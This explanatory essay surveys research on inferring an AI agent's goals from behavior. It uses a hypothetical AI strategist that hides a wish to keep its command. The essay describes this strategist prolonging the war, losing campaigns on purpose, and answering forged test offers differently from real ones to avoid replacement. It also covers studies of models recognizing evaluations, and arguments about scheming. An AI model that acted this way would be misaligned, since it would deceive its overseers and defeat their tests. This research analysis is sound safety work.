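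Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two noisy agents that have the same reward function but face different dynamics or have different discount factors. If the observer knows both complete policies and the two worlds differ enough, the reward is determined up to a constant. For example, with 100 situations and five actions, there are 200 unknowns, one for the value of each situation in each world. There are 500 equations, because both worlds must imply the same reward for every action in every situation. The worlds differ enough if these equations leave only a constant undetermined. If the worlds are nearly alike, the equations may be solvable in principle, but a small error in estimating either policy will produce a large error in the reward.

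Cao and colleagues' condition is awkward to check, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with one that a computer can verify. They arrange the equations in a table and compute its rank, the number of columns that are independent of one another. With n situations, two agents are enough to identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. They tested this on a grid of 100 squares where a move sometimes took the agent to a random neighboring square. Two agents were enough when the rate of random moves was 40 percent for one and 20 percent for the other, and also when the rate was the same but their discount factors differed. They add that the two agents could be one agent whose world changes over time, if it adapts to the changes.

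An observer can rarely change how patient an agent is, but a fixed daily chance that everything ends works like a lower discount factor. A deadline can also help, because the agent behaves differently as it approaches. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues, show that this variation can replace observing the agent in a second environment. This requires that the reward not change over time, that the observer know what the agent receives at the deadline, and that the agent's actions allow sufficiently varied routes through the situations. A strategist with a fixed term of office might therefore reveal more about its objectives than one that serves indefinitely.

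### Preferences about things the agent can't affect

Rolland and colleagues also prove that in some worlds no number of agents is enough. The problem comes from exogenous variables, such as the weather, which change regardless of what the agent does. If a strategist gets an extra reward for every sunny day, this never affects its orders, because no order can change the weather. An experimenter can vary the climate from war to war and still not detect the preference.

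A hidden taste for sunshine is harmless, but the same argument applies to everything the agent couldn't influence during the experiments. Suppose the strategist cares who governs the country. As long as nothing in the war affects politics, this preference has no effect on its orders in any campaign. The preference could start to affect its behavior once a run of victories had made it influential.

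This is why Rolland and colleagues consider the full reward too ambitious a goal in some settings. In a grid with a changing wind, they could not identify the reward, but observing four agents that had faced different wind patterns was enough to find a reward that produced the right policy under new patterns, which the agent still could not control. They also show that an observer can identify the reward by assuming more about it. In a model of a firm that invests under random productivity shocks, the reward was unidentifiable until they assumed it was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment. Observing two firms that faced different shocks was then enough to recover the exact weights. Accountants can supply a plausible list of such terms for a firm, but nobody has one for an AI strategist.

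### Choosing worlds when demonstrations are expensive

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take up Amin and Singh's question of what to try next, but for noisy agents. Their observer sees only a few runs through each world instead of the complete policy. It first goes through the available worlds in turn. Once its estimate of the reward is good enough to guide the search, it moves to the world where it can still learn the most, counting only aspects of the reward that affect how an agent should act in at least one of the available worlds.

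The measure of success is how much an agent would lose, judged by the true reward, if it acted on the inferred one. In the worst world on the list, this loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the total number of runs. The rate doesn't depend on how many worlds are on the list, although a longer list requires a longer initial phase. A world that isn't on the list has an additional error from aspects of the reward that no listed world reveals. Only a better list would reduce this error, however many runs are watched.

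In one experiment, the list held 100 random mazes of 49 squares, with three goals of unknown value. When the observer skipped the initial phase and chose mazes actively, 20 runs did as well as 100 runs spread evenly over the mazes. The method often picked mazes in which walls cut off every goal. A noisy agent with nothing to gain wanders evenly, so the observer learns that it doesn't prefer any of the squares it can reach.

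In another experiment, Villin and colleagues tested how well the inferred rewards carried over to new worlds. They gathered 100 runs from a set of ten worlds that differed unevenly from one another, then measured the worst loss across 1,000 unseen worlds. It was 0.126 when the observer actively chose the worlds, 0.196 when it took them in turn, and 0.244 when all the runs came from a single world. Active choice roughly halved the worst loss compared with using a single world, but did not eliminate it. All of these worlds were tiny, and the guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer already knows.

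### What the observer has to know and control

If the assumptions of these theorems hold, the experimental part of the ambiguity goes away. It is much less clear that the assumptions hold for an agent like the strategist.

One assumption is that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. Amin and Singh's agent never makes a mistake, and the noisy agents randomize by an exact formula with a known λ. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds when the model of the agent is wrong, but with an extra error proportional to how far the agent falls short of what the model predicts. The problem is different and harder for an observer who has no idea how rational the agent is.

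The observer also has to know the dynamics. Rolland and colleagues warn that tiny errors in the estimated dynamics can change the rank of their table, so they require the table to pass the test by a margin that grows with the possible error. The leaders would therefore have to know how the enemy responds to every order. The strategist has to know the dynamics too. Suppose the leaders secretly arrange for attacks to end in Stalemate, but the strategist still believes they lead to Victory. A strategist with objective A would then attack, and the leaders would conclude that it had objective B.

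The leaders also can't redesign the war. New fronts and seasons will give them some variation, but it may never include the case they need. In the two-decision war, it would have to include attacks with less than a one-in-nine chance of success, which a sensible army avoids. The leaders could create such cases with simulations, war games and staged events, but then they need the strategist to behave in a staged event as it would in a real one.

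### When the agent can recognize a test

Suppose the leaders forge a peace offer from the enemy and show it to the strategist. If a strategist that wants to keep its command can tell that the offer is fake, it loses nothing by recommending acceptance, and it gives the leaders no reason to replace it. It then gives the same advice as a strategist that wants victory.

The theorems about several worlds don't apply here, because they assume that an experiment changes the dynamics and leaves the situations alone. If an agent can spot a forgery, a forged offer and a real one are different situations, and its policy can treat them differently. The leaders now have a longer record, but it still doesn't include a real peace offer.

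Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a version of this for AI systems. The paper defines an evaluation as a finite set of possible exchanges between a tester and an agent. The agent also receives a signal correlated with being evaluated, such as the format of its instructions. Santos-Grueiro assumes that the tester sees only the exchanges in the evaluation, that some candidate policies respond to the signal, and that two of the candidates behave identically throughout the evaluation but differently elsewhere. No test confined to those exchanges can then tell the two apart. The probability of an exchange depends on what the tester does and how the agent responds, and the two candidates respond identically, so they produce every possible set of results with the same probability.

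Most of the conclusion follows directly from the assumption that two such candidates exist. Any finite test leaves some exchanges untried, and two policies could differ there even if neither responded to a signal. The signal matters because it lets them differ on ordinary tasks. A tester could otherwise hope to cover the everyday cases and leave only strange ones unexamined. But a policy that responds to the signal can answer the same request one way in a test and another way in real use, and more tests of the same recognizable kind won't reveal the difference. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and says it doesn't contradict the theorems on recovering rewards, which assume that the agent's policy doesn't depend on how the observer collects the data.

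Agents that perform almost identically in tests can perform very differently elsewhere, as a simulation by Santos-Grueiro shows. He wrote rules for several agents that had to cross a grid containing deadly lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always marked the crossing. One agent avoided lava everywhere, while another avoided it where guardrails were dense and took shortcuts elsewhere. Across 100,000 test runs, the first failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent. When the guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed in 0.024 percent of runs and the second in 48 percent.

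Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to give one of two harmless labels, depending on whether its instructions announced an evaluation. It did this without error on prompts it had not seen before, so a present-day model can have a policy that depends on signs of testing. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such policies, because the training examples spelled this one out. The model had probably learned to react to particular wording rather than to recognize evaluations. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements without changing their meaning, the model gave the intended label only 16 percent of the time, and two times out of three it gave no valid label. The experiment gives no evidence about whether a model has aims that it would hide. Santos-Grueiro says that good behavior in a test does not imply deception, and that tests remain indispensable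 for measuring what systems can do and filtering out clearly incompetent ones.

The paper also has a result that is more useful to people who design tests. It limits how far an agent's behavior in tests can differ from its behavior in real use:

difference ≤ √(2 × I)

The difference is the largest gap between the probability of any kind of response in tests and its probability in real use. I is the amount of information, in nats (units based on natural logarithms), that the agent's observations carry about whether it is in a test or in real use. Suppose the two settings are equally common, and the only sign available lets the agent guess correctly 60 percent of the time. Then I is about 0.02, and no response can be more than about 20 percentage points more common in one setting than in the other. If the agent could guess correctly 75 percent of the time, the limit would be about 51 points.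 If its observations carried no information, the difference would be zero.

Realistic tests are therefore a remedy, but the standard for realism is high. An agent can use any difference between tests and real use to tell them apart, including a difference in subject matter. If the leaders never include a peace offer in their tests, a peace offer is a sign that the situation is real.

### How well current models recognize tests

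*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) reports that the most capable language models can often recognize when they are being evaluated. The benchmark uses transcripts from a range of real deployments and from the evaluations that developers describe in system cards (the documents they publish alongside new models). It measures how reliably a model recognizes evaluations and how easy each evaluation is to detect.

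They found two flaws in earlier measurements. First, the results depended on which model had written the deployment transcripts, which accounted for 11.25 percent of the variance and could change the models' ranking. Second, a prompt that worked well for getting one model to identify evaluations could do little better than chance with another. The general finding that models often recognize tests is therefore better supported than any ranking of models, or any claim that a particular model can't recognize them.

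A model may recognize a test without changing its behavior. Low recognition scores also provide only limited reassurance. Santos-Grueiro's bound requires an upper limit on how well the agent can recognize a test, but a recognition score supplies only a lower limit, because the model may notice signs that the prompt failed to draw out, and a model with something to hide could pretend not to notice.

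The part of the benchmark that compares evaluations might be more useful to the leaders. They could draft many forged peace offers, ask models similar to the strategist to pick out the fakes, and use the ones the models most often mistake for real. But they would need real offers to mix in, and the enemy hasn't made any.

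## What if we do not know how rational the agent is?

So far the observer has known how the strategist turns its objective into orders. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) drops this assumption. Without it, even the complete policy doesn't rule out any objective, and further experiments don't help. The paper is about people, who make systematic mistakes, and machines that might learn what people want by watching them. But leaders who watch an AI strategist also have to decide which of its orders were mistakes.

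Suppose that in the twelfth campaign the strategist lets a beaten army slip away. This is a mistake if it wants victory, but a good move if it wants to keep its command, because the war will go on. An observer who thinks the strategist almost never errs will suspect that it wants to keep its command, while one who thinks it errs now and then can still believe that it wants victory.

### Behavior as the product of a planner and a reward

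A planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. All of the agent's skill, biases and blind spots belong to the planner, and everything it wants belongs to the reward function. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π if the planner produces that policy when it receives that reward function:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the dynamics and the complete policy, and can therefore predict everything the agent will do. The observer only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

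For any policy and any reward function, some planner (a rule that turns reward functions into policies) produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore its reward function and always return the observed policy. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, and it rules out few planners, only those that could not produce the policy from any reward function.

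The planner in the proof is contrived, but more natural planners cause the same problem. In the two-decision war, an observer who knew the complete policy could tell objective A from objective C, which rewards keeping command, only by assuming that the strategist was rational. A strategist with objective C might attack to keep command, then mistakenly hand it back at Victory.

Changing the war doesn't solve this. If an experimenter tries a thousand versions of it, the agent's orders for every situation in every version form one larger policy, and the theorem applies to that policy too. An agent may plan well in some wars and badly in others, so observing it in one doesn't establish how rational it is in the next. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat unknown rationality as a third kind of unidentifiability, in addition to the two Amin and Singh described.

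An observer could try to work with probabilities instead. The probability of seeing a policy π, if the agent has the reward function R, is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over every planner p, and P(p) is the prior probability that the agent has that planner. Without those priors, the left-hand side is undefined, so the observer can't compare reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

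### Explanations that fit any policy

Three planner-reward pairs fit every policy and reveal nothing about what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

- An indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. The agent wants nothing and follows its policy like a set of reflexes.
- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else.
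- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else.

The anti-greedy pair reverses both the planner and the reward function of the greedy pair, and an observer can reverse any other pair in the same way. A planner that minimizes the negative of a reward function produces exactly the same behavior as one that maximizes the reward function itself.

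All of the following explanations fit a strategist that attacks and then hands back command:

| How the strategist plans | Reward for attacking | Holding | Handing back command | Keeping command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes its total (objective A) | −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximizes its total, but blunders at Victory (objective C) | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores its reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
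| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Minimizes its total (negative of A) | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Two agents with opposite objectives can act alike even when neither is an absurd-looking minimizing planner. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls with a full house that only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat. She might want money and think Bob is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she might want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and his confident play has convinced her that he holds them. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand, and Alice acts rationally on her beliefs in both cases.

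Someone who could read the procedure Alice follows might tell which it was, provided its parts mean what their labels suggest. Watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards would also help. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who interpret one another's behavior this way already rely on many assumptions about how people think.

### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose a machine infers a person's objective and then pursues it on their behalf. Its regret is the difference between the highest total reward it could have earned under the person's true reward function and the total it actually earns. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with a corrupted reward signal. For any policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret any policy could have under any reward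 function.

To see why, take the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst possible totals. If the machine's total is in the lower half of that gap, it falls short of the best total by at least half the gap. If it is in the upper half, the same is true under the negative of the reward function, which swaps the best and worst outcomes. The machine's observations of the person can't rule out either reward function.

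For example, suppose the machine must decide for the strategist whether to hand back command. One choice is worth 1 to the strategist and the other −1, but the machine does not know which is which. If it simply picks one, it risks a regret of 2, the worst possible. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 in either case, which is half the worst regret and the lowest it can guarantee.

This bound matters less to leaders who only want to predict the strategist. An observer who thinks the strategist minimizes the negative of A will predict every order correctly. The mistake does harm only when somebody acts on the inferred reward, for example by offering the strategist the outcome it wants least in exchange for accepting peace.

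### Why the simplest explanation may not be the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that favoring simple hypotheses doesn't work for inferring an agent's planner and reward from its behavior. Researchers use this policy, known as Occam's razor, to get around other no-free-lunch theorems, which are common in machine learning. The best known shows that any two optimization algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Most of these theorems do little practical harm because real problems tend to have simple structure.

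They measure a pair's complexity by its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. This length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the pair they favor. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

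Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations take little code. One operation runs a planner on a reward function to get a policy. Others turn a policy into the planner that always returns it, or into the reward function that rewards the agent for following it. Another negates both the planner and the reward. A language is c-reasonable if converting any planner-reward pair into a degenerate pair, or negating both its parts, adds at most c bits to the description.

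Suppose the simplest pair that fits the policy has a program 10,000 bits long. Running that pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, and a few more instructions repackage the policy as an indifferent planner with a reward of zero. If c is 100, the resulting program is at most 10,100 bits long, and the same is true of the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. All three degenerate pairs are therefore close to the minimum length, whatever the policy.

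A similar argument covers double negatives. Negating both parts of a sensible pair gives its opposite, and negating both again restores the original, so the lengths of the two pairs differ by at most c.

These results are theorems, given a choice of c, but they leave open whether the simplest pair is the sensible one, which people would accept as a fair account of the agent's aims and errors. A typical simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. If the sensible pair were the simplest and a degenerate one were 100 bits longer, this prior would favor the sensible pair by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, so Occam's razor would identify it.

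Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, for human behavior, the sensible pair of planner and reward function is much more complex than the simplest pair. They call their arguments mostly qualitative, because anyone who could define "sensible" precisely would probably have solved the problem already.

One argument is that human biases are very detailed. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for each product and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

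They also argue that people draw the line between biases and preferences in different places. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a choice between lotteries, and some changed their minds after an experimenter argued with them. If the sensible pair depends on who is judging, and when, it contains information that the policy doesn't. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's preferences from their behavior, without success.

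Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If the measure also counts running time, an indifferent planner still runs as fast as the policy it returns. A greedy planner seems slower because it has to check the reward for every action, but if it can read the reward function's code, it can find the policy inside and run that once. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs either, because each pair has at least one trivial half. Even if the two halves must be about equally complex, an observer could use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

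### Does the argument prove too much?

Critics object that the same reasoning would defeat Occam's razor everywhere. Physicists also explain what they see with a pair, the initial conditions of the universe and the laws that determine what follows from them. This pair also has degenerate rivals. In one, the universe began empty, and a single law lists every later event. In another, the initial conditions already contain the whole of history, and the laws do nothing. By the same construction as before, neither rival is much longer than the simplest pair. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics.

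The critics think the conjecture is the weak point. Anchoring and the Allais paradox suggest that a sensible account of a person is complicated, but the person's behavior is complicated too, because it comes from an enormous, messy brain. The shortest program that generates this behavior might work by running the person's real planner on their real reward function. Every degenerate pair would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs don't rule this out.

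Armstrong replies that the two tasks are different. Physicists want to predict events, including the results of experiments nobody has run, and could do so with unlimited data and computing power. The observer in the theorem already knows what the agent would do in every situation, but still has to decide which of its actions are mistakes. *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a short post by Armstrong, restates the case in terms of information. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their complete policy, so something else has to supply the rest. A degenerate pair with a reward of zero needs no bits to describe mistakes, because no action is ever a mistake, while a sensible pair has to specify how large the mistake is in each situation.

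But a pair can answer more questions than the policy does without having a longer description, if a short rule derives the answers from the policy. Nobody has found such a rule for people, which is some evidence for the conjecture but doesn't establish it. The critics are right that the formal results alone don't show that Occam's razor fails.

The conjecture is even less certain to hold for an AI strategist. A traditional chess program searches possible moves and scores the resulting positions, and its search procedure and scoring rule are far shorter than a list of its moves in every position. If the strategist works like this, the shortest description of its behavior probably includes its real objective. If it is a large neural network trained end to end, its shortest description might not divide into a planner and a reward.

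The double negative remains a problem even if the conjecture is false. A difference of ten bits would favor one of the two pairs by about 1,000 to 1, but which pair is shorter may depend on whether the language has a built-in instruction for finding the largest number in a list or the smallest. Control engineers, who minimize costs, would describe a strategist with objective A as minimizing the negative of A. They know that the numbers are costs, so they wouldn't conclude that the strategist hates handing back command. The policy alone doesn't show whether high numbers are good or bad for the agent.

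### Assumptions that behavior cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which nobody could deduce from observations alone. These include assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that keeps pressing one button. If an outsider presses a separate switch, the agent changes to another button, and a second press of the switch changes it back. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch interferes with it. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch corrects a bad habit. Or it may want to press whichever button the outsider selects. The observer knows the agent's entire procedure, which is only a few lines long, but still has to decide whether the switch gives the agent an instruction or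 disrupts its planning. The leaders would have the same problem if their strategist became more cautious whenever a minister visited headquarters.

Every method in the earlier sections relied on an assumption of this kind. Economists who infer preferences from purchases assume that shoppers choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as an approximation but warn that a person who fails to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail. Cao and colleagues assume that an agent's mistakes are random. Even if the leaders ask the strategist what it wants, they have to assume that it answers honestly, because its answer is one more action in its policy.

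A normative assumption can be much simpler than the objective it picks out, as Armstrong points out in *normative assumptions need not be complex*. For example, the assumption that the agent never makes a mistake is short, but it rules out most of the planner-reward pairs that fit a policy.

People routinely judge one another's motives and often agree, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. These assumptions may serve people well because human minds are broadly alike. Leaders who interpret an AI strategist as they would a human general apply these assumptions to a very different kind of mind.

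If an observer has access to agents with known objectives, they could learn how those agents plan and use that to infer the unknown objective of another agent. The normative assumption here is that the new agent plans like the old ones. Skalse notes that in 2019 Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, and found significant practical difficulties.

### Is an excellent strategist evidently rational?

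A strategist that has won thirty campaigns doesn't look like an agent that follows reflexes or minimizes its own reward. It therefore seems highly rational, and if it is, the theorem about unknown rationality wouldn't matter.

But the leaders can't measure how rational the strategist is without assuming what it wants. They call it excellent because it is good at winning, which is what they want. Suppose military experts review its 600 orders and judge that 594 were the best available for achieving victory. In the other six, it let a beaten enemy withdraw, so the experts would say it was right 99 percent of the time. If it wants to keep its command, all 600 orders may have been correct.

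The record is still good evidence of competence. Winning thirty campaigns takes accurate beliefs about the war and careful planning, and an agent's errors would be very unlikely to lead to victory every time. The leaders can reasonably conclude that the strategist skillfully brings about victories, either for their own sake or as a means to something else. This conclusion rests on a modest normative assumption that they have good reason to accept.

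The stronger assumption that the strategist is perfectly rational eliminates the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy planners, along with every planner that makes mistakes or minimizes reward. But the whole feasible set of rewards remains, including two of the degenerate ones: a reward of zero everywhere, and a reward for doing whatever the agent did.

If we assume the strategist is rational, its complete policy rules out the negative of A. A rational strategist with that objective would keep command at Victory, because keeping is worth 0 and handing back is worth −1. But it would still attack, since attacking is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 and holding is worth 0. So if the record contains only attacks, a perfectly rational strategist could have either A or its negative as its objective.

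The leaders should also be careful about extending the assumption beyond the battlefield, because a strategist that is superb at moving troops could be a poor judge of treaties. If it advises against a fair peace offer, the leaders will have to decide whether it misunderstood the terms or wants the war to continue, and its thirty victories give them little evidence about its skill in diplomacy.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

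In practice, an observer has to assume some planner, and that planner will be at least slightly wrong. Steinhardt and Evans describe how such errors distort what the observer infers. If a person walks to a cafe that turns out to be closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk, not a drink. If someone keeps forgetting their password, an observer whose model leaves out forgetting may infer that they enjoy resetting it.

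They also simulated an observer who watches Alice decide each day whether to write a paper and tries to infer how much she values finishing it. Alice has nine days, and the work lowers her utility by 1. An ideally rational person would do the work on the first day or never, because waiting gains nothing, but Alice waits until the last possible day.

One version of the observer assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, this observer was very confident that finishing was not worth the effort to her. When she finished on the last day, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it attributed all of her behavior to noise. Another version allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the present, a common human bias, and never became confident that she didn't care about finishing.

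More data may not expose a wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring work predicts their behavior correctly 99 percent of the time. An observer who understands the plan but gets some details wrong could easily predict less accurately.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how large the error in the inferred reward can be when the assumed planner is almost right. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.7 apart.

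The observed policy may contain small errors because the agent deviates slightly from the assumed planner or because the observer has too few observations. If the planner responds smoothly to changes in the reward, as the usual noisy ones do, no limit on the size of these errors guarantees a distance below 1. For example, a noisy strategist with λ = 1 might barely care what happens at Victory. If handing back command is worth 0.01 more than keeping it, the strategist hands it back 50.25 percent of the time. If keeping command is worth 0.01 more, the strategist hands it back 49.75 percent of the time. An observer who misjudges the frequency by half a percentage point could infer the opposite of the true preference.

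Skalse and Abate's result holds even if we exclude reward functions with very small numbers. It also covers reward functions of a fixed overall size, because potential shaping can add large numbers to a reward function without changing behavior.

They then show that even a tiny error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 away from the true one. In the two-decision war, suppose the strategist has objective A and a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer believes it is 0.91. The observer might infer a reward of −910.1 for attacking, 0 for holding, 1,001 for handing back command and 1,000 for keeping it. At 0.91, attacking is worth −910.1 + 0.91 × 1,001 = 0.81, so these rewards explain why the strategist attacks. At the true discount factor of 0.9, attacking is worth −910.1 + 0.9 × 1,001 = −9.2, so an agent with these rewards would hold. Scaling the rewards down doesn't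 prevent the mistake, because dividing all four by 1,001 leaves the strategist's preferences unchanged.

The same is true of errors about the dynamics. Suppose the observer thinks attacks reach Victory 99 percent of the time and end in Stalemate otherwise, but the real rate is 98 percent. The inferred reward might include a bonus of 10 when an attack reaches Victory and a penalty of 990 when it ends in Stalemate. At the assumed rate, the bonus and penalty cancel on average, since 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 990 = 0. At the real rate, they reduce the expected value of attacking by 10.

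A mistake about λ, which sets how randomly the agent acts, only multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant, so they still rank every policy correctly.

These theorems concern what an observer can guarantee. An observer who knew that objectives never involve huge rewards that almost cancel could exclude the strange objectives in the examples. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of their results, but the observer would have to be sure that the true reward was still among the candidates. Average errors may also be smaller than the worst case. Skalse cites 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the agent led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them. But researchers have spent decades trying to estimate people's discount factors and still get a wide range of answers. The leaders would have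 to estimate their strategist's discount factor from the same thirty campaigns they are using to infer its objective.

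## Does the number of fitting objectives make a harmful one likely?

A record like the strategist's fits many objectives, and leaders would dislike a lot of them. The theorems about identifiability show which objectives are possible, but an observer also needs a prior to say how probable each one is. The theorems alone therefore don't establish that the true objective is probably a bad one.

### How a record changes the odds

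Bayes' rule gives the effect of a record on the odds between two candidate objectives:

odds afterward = odds beforehand × (probability of the record under the intended objective ÷ its probability under the rival)

Suppose the leaders consider only two possible objectives for the strategist, victory and keeping its command, and initially think victory is four times as likely. If a strategist with either objective has a 90 percent chance of winning each campaign, each win multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so they remain 4 to 1 after twenty wins or a thousand.

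Suppose that a strategist that wants to keep its command would sometimes lose a campaign on purpose to prolong the war, and so wins only 80 percent of the time. Each win then multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125. Twenty wins multiply them by about 10.5, to 42 to 1, and thirty wins raise them to 137 to 1. A single loss would halve them, because this strategist is twice as likely to lose.

So the victories reassure the leaders only if they have some reason to think a strategist with the wrong objective would win less often. They have little reason to think so, because this government replaces strategists that lose.

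A real peace offer would be far more informative than a win. Suppose a strategist that wants victory would recommend accepting a decent offer 95 percent of the time, and one that wants to keep its command would do so 5 percent of the time. One recommendation to accept then multiplies the odds that the strategist wants victory by 19. That is about as much as 25 wins would, if the first strategist wins 90 percent of the time and the second 80 percent. *From personas to intentions: towards a science of motivations* makes a similar criticism of research on the "personas" of AI models, most of which describes how a model ordinarily behaves instead of looking for evidence that would distinguish one motive from another.

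The number of candidates doesn't appear in Bayes' rule. Suppose a thousand rivals fit the record exactly as well as the intended objective does. If the intended objective starts with a probability of 80 percent and the rivals share the other 20 percent, it still has 80 percent afterward. If all 1,001 candidates start with the same probability, it has about 0.1 percent. Anyone who argues that a harmful objective is likely because there are many rivals therefore has to defend something like equal starting probabilities.

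### The counting argument

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave an early version of the argument. They consider what happens when training produces an agent that plans toward some objective of its own. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Training selects agents for how well they perform. Developers choose what to reward, but they can't write the agent's objective into it directly.
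2. If the training environment doesn't contain enough information to distinguish between objectives, agents with many different objectives will perform equally well.
3. Very few of those objectives are the one the developers intended.
4. So most of the possible agents that perform well have an unintended objective.
5. So the agent that training actually produces probably has one too.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. Nothing else turns on the lamp, and training rewards the agent whenever it is lit. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons both press as often as they can, so they get the same score. Although the delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, training may have no way to favor the agent that wants light.

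*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training an agent in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization, in which the agent remains capable in new circumstances but pursues a different goal. The proof doesn't show how likely this is. Even if most possible agents would misgeneralize, concluding that a particular agent probably would requires a further assumption about how training selects among them.

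An unintended objective also need not be harmful. A strategist that wants victory but slightly prefers hill roads has an unintended objective that the leaders could accept. For the argument to succeed, most unintended objectives must also be dangerous.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines a version that tries to supply this. A schemer, in his sense, performs well in training to gain power later, which it wants for some further goal. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this. A strategist has to win battles and stay in command first, whether it wants to rebuild the capital or abolish the navy. To score as well, an agent that doesn't scheme needs a more specific goal. It has to want what training rewards, something that closely tracks it, or the reward itself. In that sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers score well.

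Even if most of the objectives that fit would make a model a schemer, Carlsmith doesn't think it follows that training will probably select one, because training might favor one class of agents over another. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat at a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming and still score well, so unless someone can explain why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

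He admits this isn't especially principled. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for AI systems that are goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme, if developers train them with roughly the methods of 2023, and he describes this as "just pulling a number from my gut".

### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks always overfit, meaning that they memorize their training examples and give nonsense on everything else. The prediction would follow because far more functions fit the training data and fail on other inputs than fit the training data and succeed on other inputs.

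Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A network trained on 992 pairs could give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 pairs and still have a perfect training score. Of the functions that fit the training pairs, the share that get even half of the unseen sums right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. Yet networks trained on this problem learn to add pairs they haven't seen.

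Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks with an added reward for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data, and their settings were usually close to those of good networks. Ordinary training found networks in the same region of settings that were 98.5 percent accurate on new data. The way training searches must therefore favor some of the functions that fit the training data very heavily.

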